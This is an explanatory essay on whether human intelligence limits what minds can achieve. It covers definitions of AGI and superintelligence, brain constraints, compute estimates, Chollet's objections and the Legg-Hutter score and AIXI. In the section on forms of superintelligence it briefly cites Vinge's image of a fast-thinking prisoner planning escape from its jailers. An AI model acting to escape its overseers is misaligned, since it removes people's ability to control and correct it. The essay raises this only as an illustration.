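# Is human intelligence the upper bound? The case for designing superintelligence from its foundations

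## What the question asks: intelligence, human level and superintelligence

Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of any human. The word now almost always refers to a hypothetical artificial system. One debate is about whether superintelligence is possible or human thinking is already at or near the limit. Another is about whether people should build it from a new theory of intelligence or by extending the systems that now approach human ability. Both debates depend largely on what people mean by "intelligence" and "human level", terms that researchers use in conflicting ways.

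### From the ultraintelligent machine to ASI

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think better than people do. He added that even if we could switch such machines off at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species (quoted in Wilks, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, 2019).

The classic statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided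 that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since human brains can be produced more easily in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth its cost, but thought it fairly probable that if one could be built, an ultraintelligent machine could be built for twice the money. The paper does not derive that factor of two. It also leaves open how far the intelligence explosion would go. Each machine could improve on the last by less and less, and the series could level off at some upper bound.

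The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its popular name, the singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought it more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century, but it did not. The term "artificial general intelligence" is newer than the idea. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work.

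### What AGI and superintelligence mean

Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Their definition is widely used, and they also turned it into a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score. The definition depends only on what a system achieves, so a system can count as intelligent without being conscious or thinking the way people do.

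Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind that defines its terms on this basis. It uses AGI for a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects from the start, because current models already beat people at many things while falling short at others. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to do far better than that across virtually every domain of human activity. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

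To count as an ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition fixes the technology at 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so any standard that refers to "humans" would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, a team could meet every challenge by first inventing ASI and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider defining an ASI as a system whose performance a large group of humans cannot improve. They set this definition aside, partly because it may put the bar a good deal higher and partly because it suggests, wrongly in their view, that people would then be obsolete.

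These definitions leave a large gap between AGI and ASI. A system that performed at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall between the two. Success at single tasks does not make a system ASI either. AI has produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and has moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Either job would occupy a team of specialists, but ASI requires outperforming such teams in nearly every field at once.

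### Which human is the standard

The term "human level" is vague unless it specifies which humans. The lowest standard in common use is the typical person. Surveys of experts have often asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Burnell and colleagues propose a standard that is easier to measure. They would give the same tests to the machine and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, covering ten areas such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in it, though they caution that no practical sample captures the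 full range of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets its standard somewhat above the typical person, at a well-educated adult.

Genewein and colleagues equate their median human with the "Competent AGI" level in an earlier DeepMind scheme, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. But Morris and colleagues take the median among adults who already have the relevant skill. The two medians are close for reading a newspaper but far apart for programming, which the median adult cannot do and the median programmer does for a living.

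Definitions of superintelligence use a higher standard of comparison. Good's standard was "any man however clever". In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote this definition in their entry on the subject for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with an organisation the size of a large company or a whole research field, rather than with an individual.

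*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the phrase "human-level", arguing that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that it has no definite reference point. That seems too strong, since a sample like the one Burnell and colleagues describe provides a reference point, if only by convention. Still, what an upper bound means depends on which humans are chosen. People who are better at mathematics than the median adult are evidence that the median adult is not the limit. The question worth debating is whether the limit is the most that people can do at their best, working together with plenty of time.

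### Humans are not fully general either

Human ability may also be narrower than people think. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that people are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He then gives examples of tasks that machines can learn and unaided people apparently cannot, such as estimating a face from a voice recording, or telling a person's age and smoking habits from a retinal image. If no human can learn these tasks, humans are not general by this definition.

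Yampolskiy also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Suppose someone cut an infant's optic nerve and inserted a device that shuffled its million fibres into a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex has mostly local connections and relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. Nobody has run this experiment, and LeCun calls it only a "quasi-mathematical demonstration". Route planning is a more ordinary example. People are good at finding the shortest path through a set of points, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest remaining point.

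LeCun and his co-authors returned to the theme in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They observe that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by the standards of humans, who are bad at it. They also report the main objection, from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the brain is general in the way that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, is general. Given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so real people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

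The two sides mostly disagree over what "can learn" means. Yampolskiy suggests that a task is outside human reach if a person would need more than 120 years to learn it at human processing speed and a computer can learn it in seconds. Hassabis and Musk set no such limit, so a brain could be capable of learning a task by their standard that is out of reach by Yampolskiy's.

Yampolskiy's definition is also very demanding. One unlearnable task is enough to disqualify a whole species, and any machine with finite resources might well fail in the same way. Nor is a creature more intelligent than people merely because it does something they cannot; bats navigate by echo, and nobody concludes that bats are cleverer. The argument does establish that human ability has edges, which is a weaker result than a greater intelligence. (Yampolskiy's vocabulary needs translating, too. In *Human ≠ AGI* "AGI"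 means the same as superintelligence, and "human-level AI" is roughly what Genewein and colleagues call AGI.)

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could exceed ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and who would have years of private time in which to plan an escape while they got through a few minutes.
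- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together. A million copies of a human-level AI, dividing up the search for a new drug, might be one. Companies and universities are collectives too, but they fall short, because the definition that Leo and Pablo give in *Collective superintelligence* requires performance vastly beyond any current cognitive system.
- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. Algebra stands in this relation to a dog. Vinge asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight, and plainly expects the answer no.

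A limit on one form of superintelligence need not limit the others. Suppose humans could, with enough patience, understand everything any mind can understand. Quality superintelligence in the strongest sense would then be impossible, but a machine that did a century of thinking in an afternoon would still far outperform people. Similarly, communication overhead might stop a collective from improving as it grew, but it would not slow down a single fast mind.

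The DeepMind definition of ASI sets a level of performance but does not specify which form of superintelligence has to reach it. A team of 20,000 experts working for ten years does 200,000 expert-years of work. To do the same work in one year, a single mind of expert quality would have to run about 200,000 times faster than a person, assuming that the team achieves no more than the sum of its members' separate efforts. That assumption understates the speed needed, since teams also pool different kinds of knowledge. Such a speed is not obviously impossible, since Bostrom puts electronic components at ten million times the speed of neurons, although faster components do not translate directly into faster thought. So a system could conceivably qualify as an ASI without having any ideas of a kind that humans could not have.

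Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for instance, could use its extra time to design a better one. This is Good's argument again, and it works only if a better kind of mind is possible.

### How current systems learn

Three training methods come up constantly in arguments about how to reach superintelligence.

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of mostly human writing. This teaches it a great deal of human knowledge and the concepts people use to express it.

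In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward when they succeed, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned it. The system can discover methods that nobody showed it, as long as someone can specify what counts as success.

In self-play, a system trains by reinforcement learning against copies of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as it does. The method suits games such as chess and Go, where the rules determine who has won, and it needs no records of human play.

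Good foresaw some of this in 1965. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and that an instructor would teach it much as one teaches a child.

### The existence claim and the design claim

The existence claim is that an intelligence greater than human intelligence is possible. The design claim is that people should build it from foundations, meaning from a theory of intelligence or from the system's own experience, without human-level AI or human data as the base. The existence claim does not imply the design claim, because even if humans are not the limit, a machine built on human thought could still surpass them.

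Many people accept the first claim without the second. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, but the four pathways to ASI they describe all start from AGI. Vinge was more certain that superhuman intelligence was coming, but thought it would probably be easier to reach by amplifying human minds with computers, because in humans the hardest development problems "have already been solved".

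The reverse combination is rarer but coherent. An engineer could believe that no mind could surpass the best human ones, and also that a model trained on human text can only imitate. This engineer would want to start from a theory of intelligence just to reach human level, so the case for foundations would hold even if superintelligence were impossible. Vinge mentions another motive, unrelated to how high intelligence can go, which is that a creature built from scratch might turn out more benign than one that evolved through millions of years of violent competition.

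It is hard to say whether Good favored designing superintelligence from its foundations. He wrote in 1965 that designers first need to understand more about the brain, or thought, or both, but the foundation he had in mind was largely the human brain, and he expected people to build the first machine in their own image. He expected ultraintelligent machines to build the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

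The two claims also need different evidence. One system that clearly outperformed the best human collectives would prove the existence claim, whatever its makers started from. If they started from human text and a human-level model, the system would also refute the view that only a fresh design can reach superintelligence. The design claim is a comparison, so its supporters have to show that starting from foundations leads to greater intelligence than extending human-level AI does, or reaches superintelligence sooner or more safely.

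## The argument that human brains are not the limit

A common argument for the existence claim is that human intelligence depends on an organ that evolved under tight limits, which machines do not share. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives one version on its page *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022). Carlsmith (2021) gives a shorter one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adds a premise about how people could go from building a human-level machine to building a better one. All three versions share the core argument below.

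1. Evolution produced human intelligence under constraints. The brain had to fit in a skull, run on little energy and compute with slow neurons, and natural selection rewarded reproduction, not thought for its own sake.
2. These constraints do not bind machines.
3. Removing them would raise intelligence.
4. Therefore human intelligence is not a maximum.

Premises 1 and 2 are mostly matters of biology and engineering. Premise 3 is harder to test and attracts most of the serious objections. Carlsmith writes that human cognitive abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". AI Impacts is more cautious, saying that it knows of no reason to think brains are near the limit but has not seen a careful accounting of how much room is left.

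### The limits under which the brain evolved

*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* reports that the brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses 20–25% of the body's energy, roughly 20 watts. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman points out in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) that bigger brains in primates also go with single births, longer childhoods and slower reproduction. Natural selection would have worked against an ancestor who thought better but left fewer descendants.

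Hofman thinks the birth canal probably does not limit brain size, although popular versions of the argument tend to cite it. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter from an online book, lists it alongside slow neurons as a reason human intelligence stopped where it did. Hofman also thinks energy and heat alone would probably not limit the brain until it was at least ten times larger than it is now.

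In Hofman's account, the limit comes from wiring. If every processing unit in the cortex were connected to every other, *U* units would need *U*(*U* − 1) connections, so doubling the units would roughly quadruple the wiring. Real brains save space by connecting each unit to only some of the others (about a thousand, in humans). Even so, white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, rises from 9% of brain volume in the pygmy marmoset to about 35% in humans, and would take up about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre primate brain. Signals also take longer to travel along longer cables.

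Hofman's model leaves room for biological intelligence greater than ours. It peaks at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size, and puts modern humans at about two-thirds of the maximum. An older model by Cochrane and colleagues, which Hofman cites, puts us 20–30% below the best possible, with the optimum at about twice the current volume. Hofman still concludes that evolution has nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, because no series of small improvements seems to lead from the present brain to the optimum.

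The model also does not measure thinking itself. The quantity that peaks at 3,500 cubic centimetres is the volume of the brain outside the neocortex, which Hofman treats, perhaps reasonably, as a sign of how well the whole brain can integrate information. Both models also assume brains made of neurons on the existing plan. The ceiling they predict comes from slow signals and bulky wiring, which are the kind of constraints premise 1 describes. Hofman's work is therefore a reason to doubt that biology will produce much better brains, but not that machines could surpass them.

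### Brains and electronics in numbers

Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary computer's clock ticks about two billion times a second. Bostrom's figure of ten million to one comes from this comparison. Carlsmith adds that nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres per second at most, while optical signals travel at up to 300 million metres per second, a ratio of about a million.

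The figure for nerves is probably too high for the cortex. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* cites speeds of up to 27 metres per second in monkeys and suggests about 30 for the long fibres of the human brain. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) stimulated the brains of 17 patients through implanted electrodes and found that most connections were slow and a few were fast (*White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*). The optical signal is ten million times faster than a nerve signal travelling at 30 metres per second.

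Total computation is a better comparison than the speed of single parts. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on numbers) per second, or FLOP/s. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods of estimating the answer. One method was to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. Another was to scale up from a part that machines can already imitate, such as the retina. A third used the brain's energy budget and the physics of computation to find an upper limit.

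Carlsmith found it plausible that matching the human brain takes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. In 2020, a chip costing about $10,000 could already perform 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer could perform 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The estimates are rough, and they leave out memory, the speed of moving data and, most importantly, software. But if they are anywhere near right, there is no reason to expect hardware to be limited to the amount of computation in one brain.

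The brain does much better than computers on energy use. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* compares the brain's 12 watts (estimates vary) with the 21 megawatts of Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, which performed 1.685 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. The paper accepts that superintelligence is possible in principle but concludes that it is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because it would need far more energy than civilisation can supply.

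The strength of this objection depends on which estimate in Carlsmith's range is right. At Frontier's efficiency, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s takes about 12 kilowatts, which is a thousand times what a brain uses but only as much as several household ovens. At 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, matching a brain would take about 12 gigawatts, the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors, and the objection would be serious for hardware of that kind.

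*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* goes further and estimates that the brain has reached 79% of the physical limit on energy efficiency, while the best chips are about a billion times less efficient than their own limit allows. If this is correct, evolution, which had to economise on energy, has made the brain close to optimal in thought per joule. A less efficient machine can still think better than a brain if it has enough electricity. So premise 2 needs a small correction, because energy does constrain machines, but a machine can draw on a power station, which supplies far more energy than a body can.

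### Which digital advantages could change the quality of thought

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. They do not separate the advantages that would let a machine do more of the kind of work humans do (quantity) from those that might let it do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice (quality). The last column below roughly sorts them this way.

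| Advantage | What it allows | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books in seconds | Mostly quantity |
| Internal processing speed | Longer chains of reasoning, or many at once, in the same time | Quantity |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more material in use at once; memorising large parts of the internet | Quality as well as quantity |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | Neither directly |
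| Lossless replication | Copying a system with all its memories; pausing and restoring it | Quantity |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Pooling what many copies have learned | Quantity, and possibly quality |

Chalmers stipulates that a mind that merely runs faster is no more intelligent. This is too strict if intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, since many goals have deadlines. But speed alone is weak evidence for a different kind of thought. Speed might matter more for computations whose steps must be done in sequence. *Plenty of Room Above Us* cites an old estimate that the brain cannot quickly perform any computation of more than about a hundred sequential steps, because neurons are so slow. A person with a notebook can complete longer computations, but not quickly.

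Memory is the better candidate for a gain in quality. Some problems may depend on seeing how a thousand facts fit together, and a person can only bring a few to mind at a time. Writing the facts down helps store them, but it doesn't let the person consider them all at once. Whether this counts as a difference in quality depends on how one reads "in practice cannot do", since a person with unlimited patience might solve such problems step by step.

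Shared experience is the advantage least like anything people have. Identical copies of a neural network can average the adjustments each makes while learning, so every copy benefits directly from what the others learn. People have to put what they learn into words, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech carries about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages compared. It also cites Zheng and Meister's estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second while behaviour puts out about ten.

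*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure counts only what changes the result of a task, so for typing it includes the choice of key but not the force of the keystroke. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski have objected that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Deliberate thought is what matters for comparing how minds pass on science. Genewein and colleagues also caution that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough to learn which actions cause what.

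The list has no separate row for editability, the property that bears most directly on quality. Engineers can edit a machine's design, but nobody can do much to rearrange a brain. Editability matters for quality because it allows the design itself to change, whereas memory and speed only give more of what the design already has.

Machines' ability to communicate far more than people can, supposedly an advantage, might also be a handicap. Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues discuss, argues that people form deep models of the world and layers of abstraction because they can communicate so little. A machine that can send and receive almost everything might never need such abstractions, and so might not develop them. If Lawrence is right, premise 3 fails for at least one constraint, because removing that constraint would remove a cause of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues reply that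 models trained on human data seem to reason with human abstractions to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough. A simpler reply is that designers can add a bottleneck to a machine if it turns out to help, and remove it later.

Genewein and colleagues hedge their conclusion in a way that fits this sorting. They predict that AI will probably pass the human level, but they commit to this only for groups of AI systems working together. The case that a single machine could think better than humans is less secure than the case that many machines could surpass us by pooling good ideas.

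### From chimpanzees to humans, and no further?

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 420 grams and a human's about 1,350, and Hofman stresses how similar primate brains are in design. Yet only humans have built particle accelerators. The argument is that if a threefold enlargement and some rewiring made that much difference, another such step might make as much again. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates how hard it might be for us to understand what such a step would produce. Someone in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew the law relating temperature and pressure. MIRI thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans is similar in kind to the gap between that person and us, but much larger.

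The gap between chimpanzees and humans does not prove that anything is, or could be, as far above humans in intelligence. The step from chimpanzees to humans may have crossed a threshold that can only be crossed once, which is roughly what David Deutsch believes about the ability to explain things. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes judging human intelligence against other species, where it looks very high, from judging it on a scale that runs from zero to what is physically possible. The chimpanzee comparison is of the first kind, so it cannot show where humans fall on that scale.

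It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the brain. Carlsmith notes that a single person with no education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Carlsmith also calls a related argument, that we should fear smarter machines as chimpanzees should have feared us, "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice.

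Differences among people are better evidence than differences between humans and other species, which may partly reflect the knowledge humans have stored in libraries. People with similar schooling still differ a great deal in what they can work out, and Carlsmith counts this variation in favour of premise 3. It shows that small differences between brains can matter at the human level too. It cannot show how far intelligence can extend above the best human, but it makes a limit exactly at that level look like a coincidence that needs explaining.

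### Tasks with no room for improvement

Some tasks do have such a limit. Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses properly plays it perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. AI Impacts adds everyday cases, such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number, where people already get most of the possible value. It argues that a machine can still do these things faster or more cheaply, and that many other tasks, like winning at Go, are different. Premise 3 depends on the second point, because the first shows only that machines could do more of this work, not that they could do it much better.

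Despite long study and intense competition, people had not come close to the limit of how well Go can be played. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, reached a level far above any human in three days. Mathematics also has room for progress beyond what people have achieved. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be.

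François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, has suggested that intelligence in general might be more like noughts and crosses. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper limit, so that raising it is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller. Past a certain point, the ball is so round that further improvement hardly matters. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but thinks the post is mostly wrong. The analogy is coherent, but it gives no reason to think that human intelligence is already near the limit, and in Go human play plainly was not.

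### Chollet's argument from environment and culture

Chollet made a broader attack in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which MIRI quotes and answers point by point. He argues that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture. If so, a better "brain in jar" would achieve little by itself, and premise 3 would be false, or at least much less important than it looks.

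Part of Chollet's case is the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. Chollet takes this to mean that general intelligence does not exist. MIRI answers with a rule for predicting coin flips that goes back to Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

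After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a one-in-six chance. Its estimates soon approach the bias of any coin, and using it sacrifices very little accuracy if the coin is fair. This makes it more general than a rule that always gives 73%. A person is more general still, because a person can notice the pattern in heads, tails, heads, tails, which Laplace's rule cannot detect. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all conceivable worlds, and in almost all of them the past is no guide to the future. In a world with regularities, some methods are more general than others, and the theorem does not imply that people are the most general.

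Chollet also argues that every known intelligence is specialised, and that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long. MIRI grants that the part of the brain that controls movement may be specialised, but points out that humans, unlike octopuses, learned to fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, although evolution had not prepared them for either.

Chollet's point about culture is stronger. Chollet writes that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence and cannot acquire language later. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) also ties human achievement to the huge communities of knowledge that written language made possible. MIRI replies that human children have nearly always grown up among other humans, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could do without them. A solution may still exist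 even though it never evolved, just as engineers use steel and wheels although natural selection never produced steel bones or wheeled limbs.

But even if Chollet is right about culture, his conclusion does not follow, because a machine can have the same libraries, laboratories and colleagues that people have. The fair comparison is between a human and a machine in the same culture, and Chollet gives no reason why the human must always do at least as well. His argument does show that a thinker's progress may lag behind improvements in its thinking, because experiments and building things take time however intelligent the person or machine is.

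### From possible to buildable

Even if a greater intelligence is physically possible, people might be unable to make one. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact arrangement of water that went over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes, which was possible, since it happened, but which nobody could reproduce on purpose. AI Impacts sees no such obstacle for superhuman AI, because building it doesn't require reproducing one exact arrangement of matter, and existing systems already do many human-like tasks to some degree.

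Chalmers's "extension premise" is that if people build human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. His reason is that the first human-level AI will probably come from an *extendible method*, which he defines as one that is easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is just a closer copy of the same mind. Machine learning is extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm and train for longer.

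Chalmers considers three objections to this argument. Humans might be as intelligent as anything can be. They might be at a local maximum, where better minds are possible but hard to reach, which is close to Hofman's view of brains. Or people might be able to create intelligence up to their own level but no higher. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible. The third is a little more plausible than he suggests, because human level is not an arbitrary limit when humans are the designers. Still, the people who built AlphaGo Zero could not play Go nearly as well as it could. They needed to know how to build a system that learns, which is a different skill from playing Go.

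If the methods that reach human level can be extended, as the extension premise holds, there is less need to design superintelligence from its foundations. The case for doing so is much stronger if training on human writing is more like simulating a brain, where a better result is only a more faithful copy.

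## Whether intelligence has one scale and a theoretical maximum

Humans can be the upper bound of intelligence only if intelligences can be ranked from lower to higher. The Legg-Hutter score ranks every possible agent on a single scale, and its inventors can name the agent that scores highest. But the scale depends on choices that nobody has justified, and some critics doubt that any single scale could be right.

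### How the Legg-Hutter score works

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions of intelligence that psychologists had proposed. Most of them had to do with succeeding at goals in situations that the individual could not fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter turned this idea into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. A chess program counts as an agent, and so does a person pressing keys.
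- *μ* (mu) is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one simple example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a reward. The sum (Σ) runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
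- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular idealised computer, called the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The halving is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for *k* = 5. The data don't rule out 58, yet 10 is the answer marked correct on intelligence tests. The Legg-Hutter score likewise favours agents that expect simple patterns.

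Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it earns almost no reward outside chess, and chess is complex enough that it carries little weight in the score. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that only kept a table of which actions had earned rewards after which observations would score higher, because it would gain a little in a huge number of environments.

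A toy case shows how the sum works. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | | **0.525** | **0.525** |

Agent A's score is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and agent B's is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.525. Agent A excels in the simplest environment and does badly in the other two, while agent B does fairly well in all three. Any average loses information in this way, so two very different minds can have the same score.

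### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about its world and uses each environment's weight, 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup>, as its starting probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability toward the hypotheses that predicted the observation. It then considers all possible future actions and responses, calculates the expected reward under the updated probabilities, and takes the first action of the best plan.

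Almost by definition, no agent can score higher than AIXI, because the score is a weighted sum of rewards and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that sum.

AIXI is therefore best on average, but not in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about roads. Genewein and colleagues say a fair comparison would first give AIXI the same training data as the specialised system. Even then, the specialised system may do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the set becomes broader.

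Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K*. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that does a job, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Even if *K* were known, working through all possible futures would be hopelessly slow. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved the stronger result that no program can even produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's choices. A program can do this for a version of AIXI that accepts actions very slightly worse than the best.

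Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can still get as close to AIXI's score as one likes. They use a version of the score in which later rewards count for less and less. A program could therefore store AIXI's first moves in a lookup table, act arbitrarily after that, and score almost as high as AIXI if the table were long enough.

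It follows that there is no best computable agent, since for any program, some other program scores higher. If human behaviour is computable, humans are therefore not the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter scale. This supports the existence claim less strongly than it seems to, because the proof shows that a suitable table exists without showing how to fill it in, and the better program might score only slightly higher.

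No one knows how far below AIXI people are, either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the definition is not easy to turn into a practical test, because a computer can only approximate the true score. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. But people should do well in the simplest environments, which count for much of the score. The numerical gap between a person's score and AIXI's could therefore be small even if AIXI could do many things that people cannot.

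### The score depends on the reference machine

A program that is short on one reference machine may be longer on another. The difference is never more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. This hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long string. In the Legg-Hutter score, however, the number of bits is an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

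In the toy case, suppose another machine reverses the complexities, so that the first environment takes 3 bits and the third takes 1. Agent B still scores 0.525, but agent A drops to 0.2625. B now counts as twice as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

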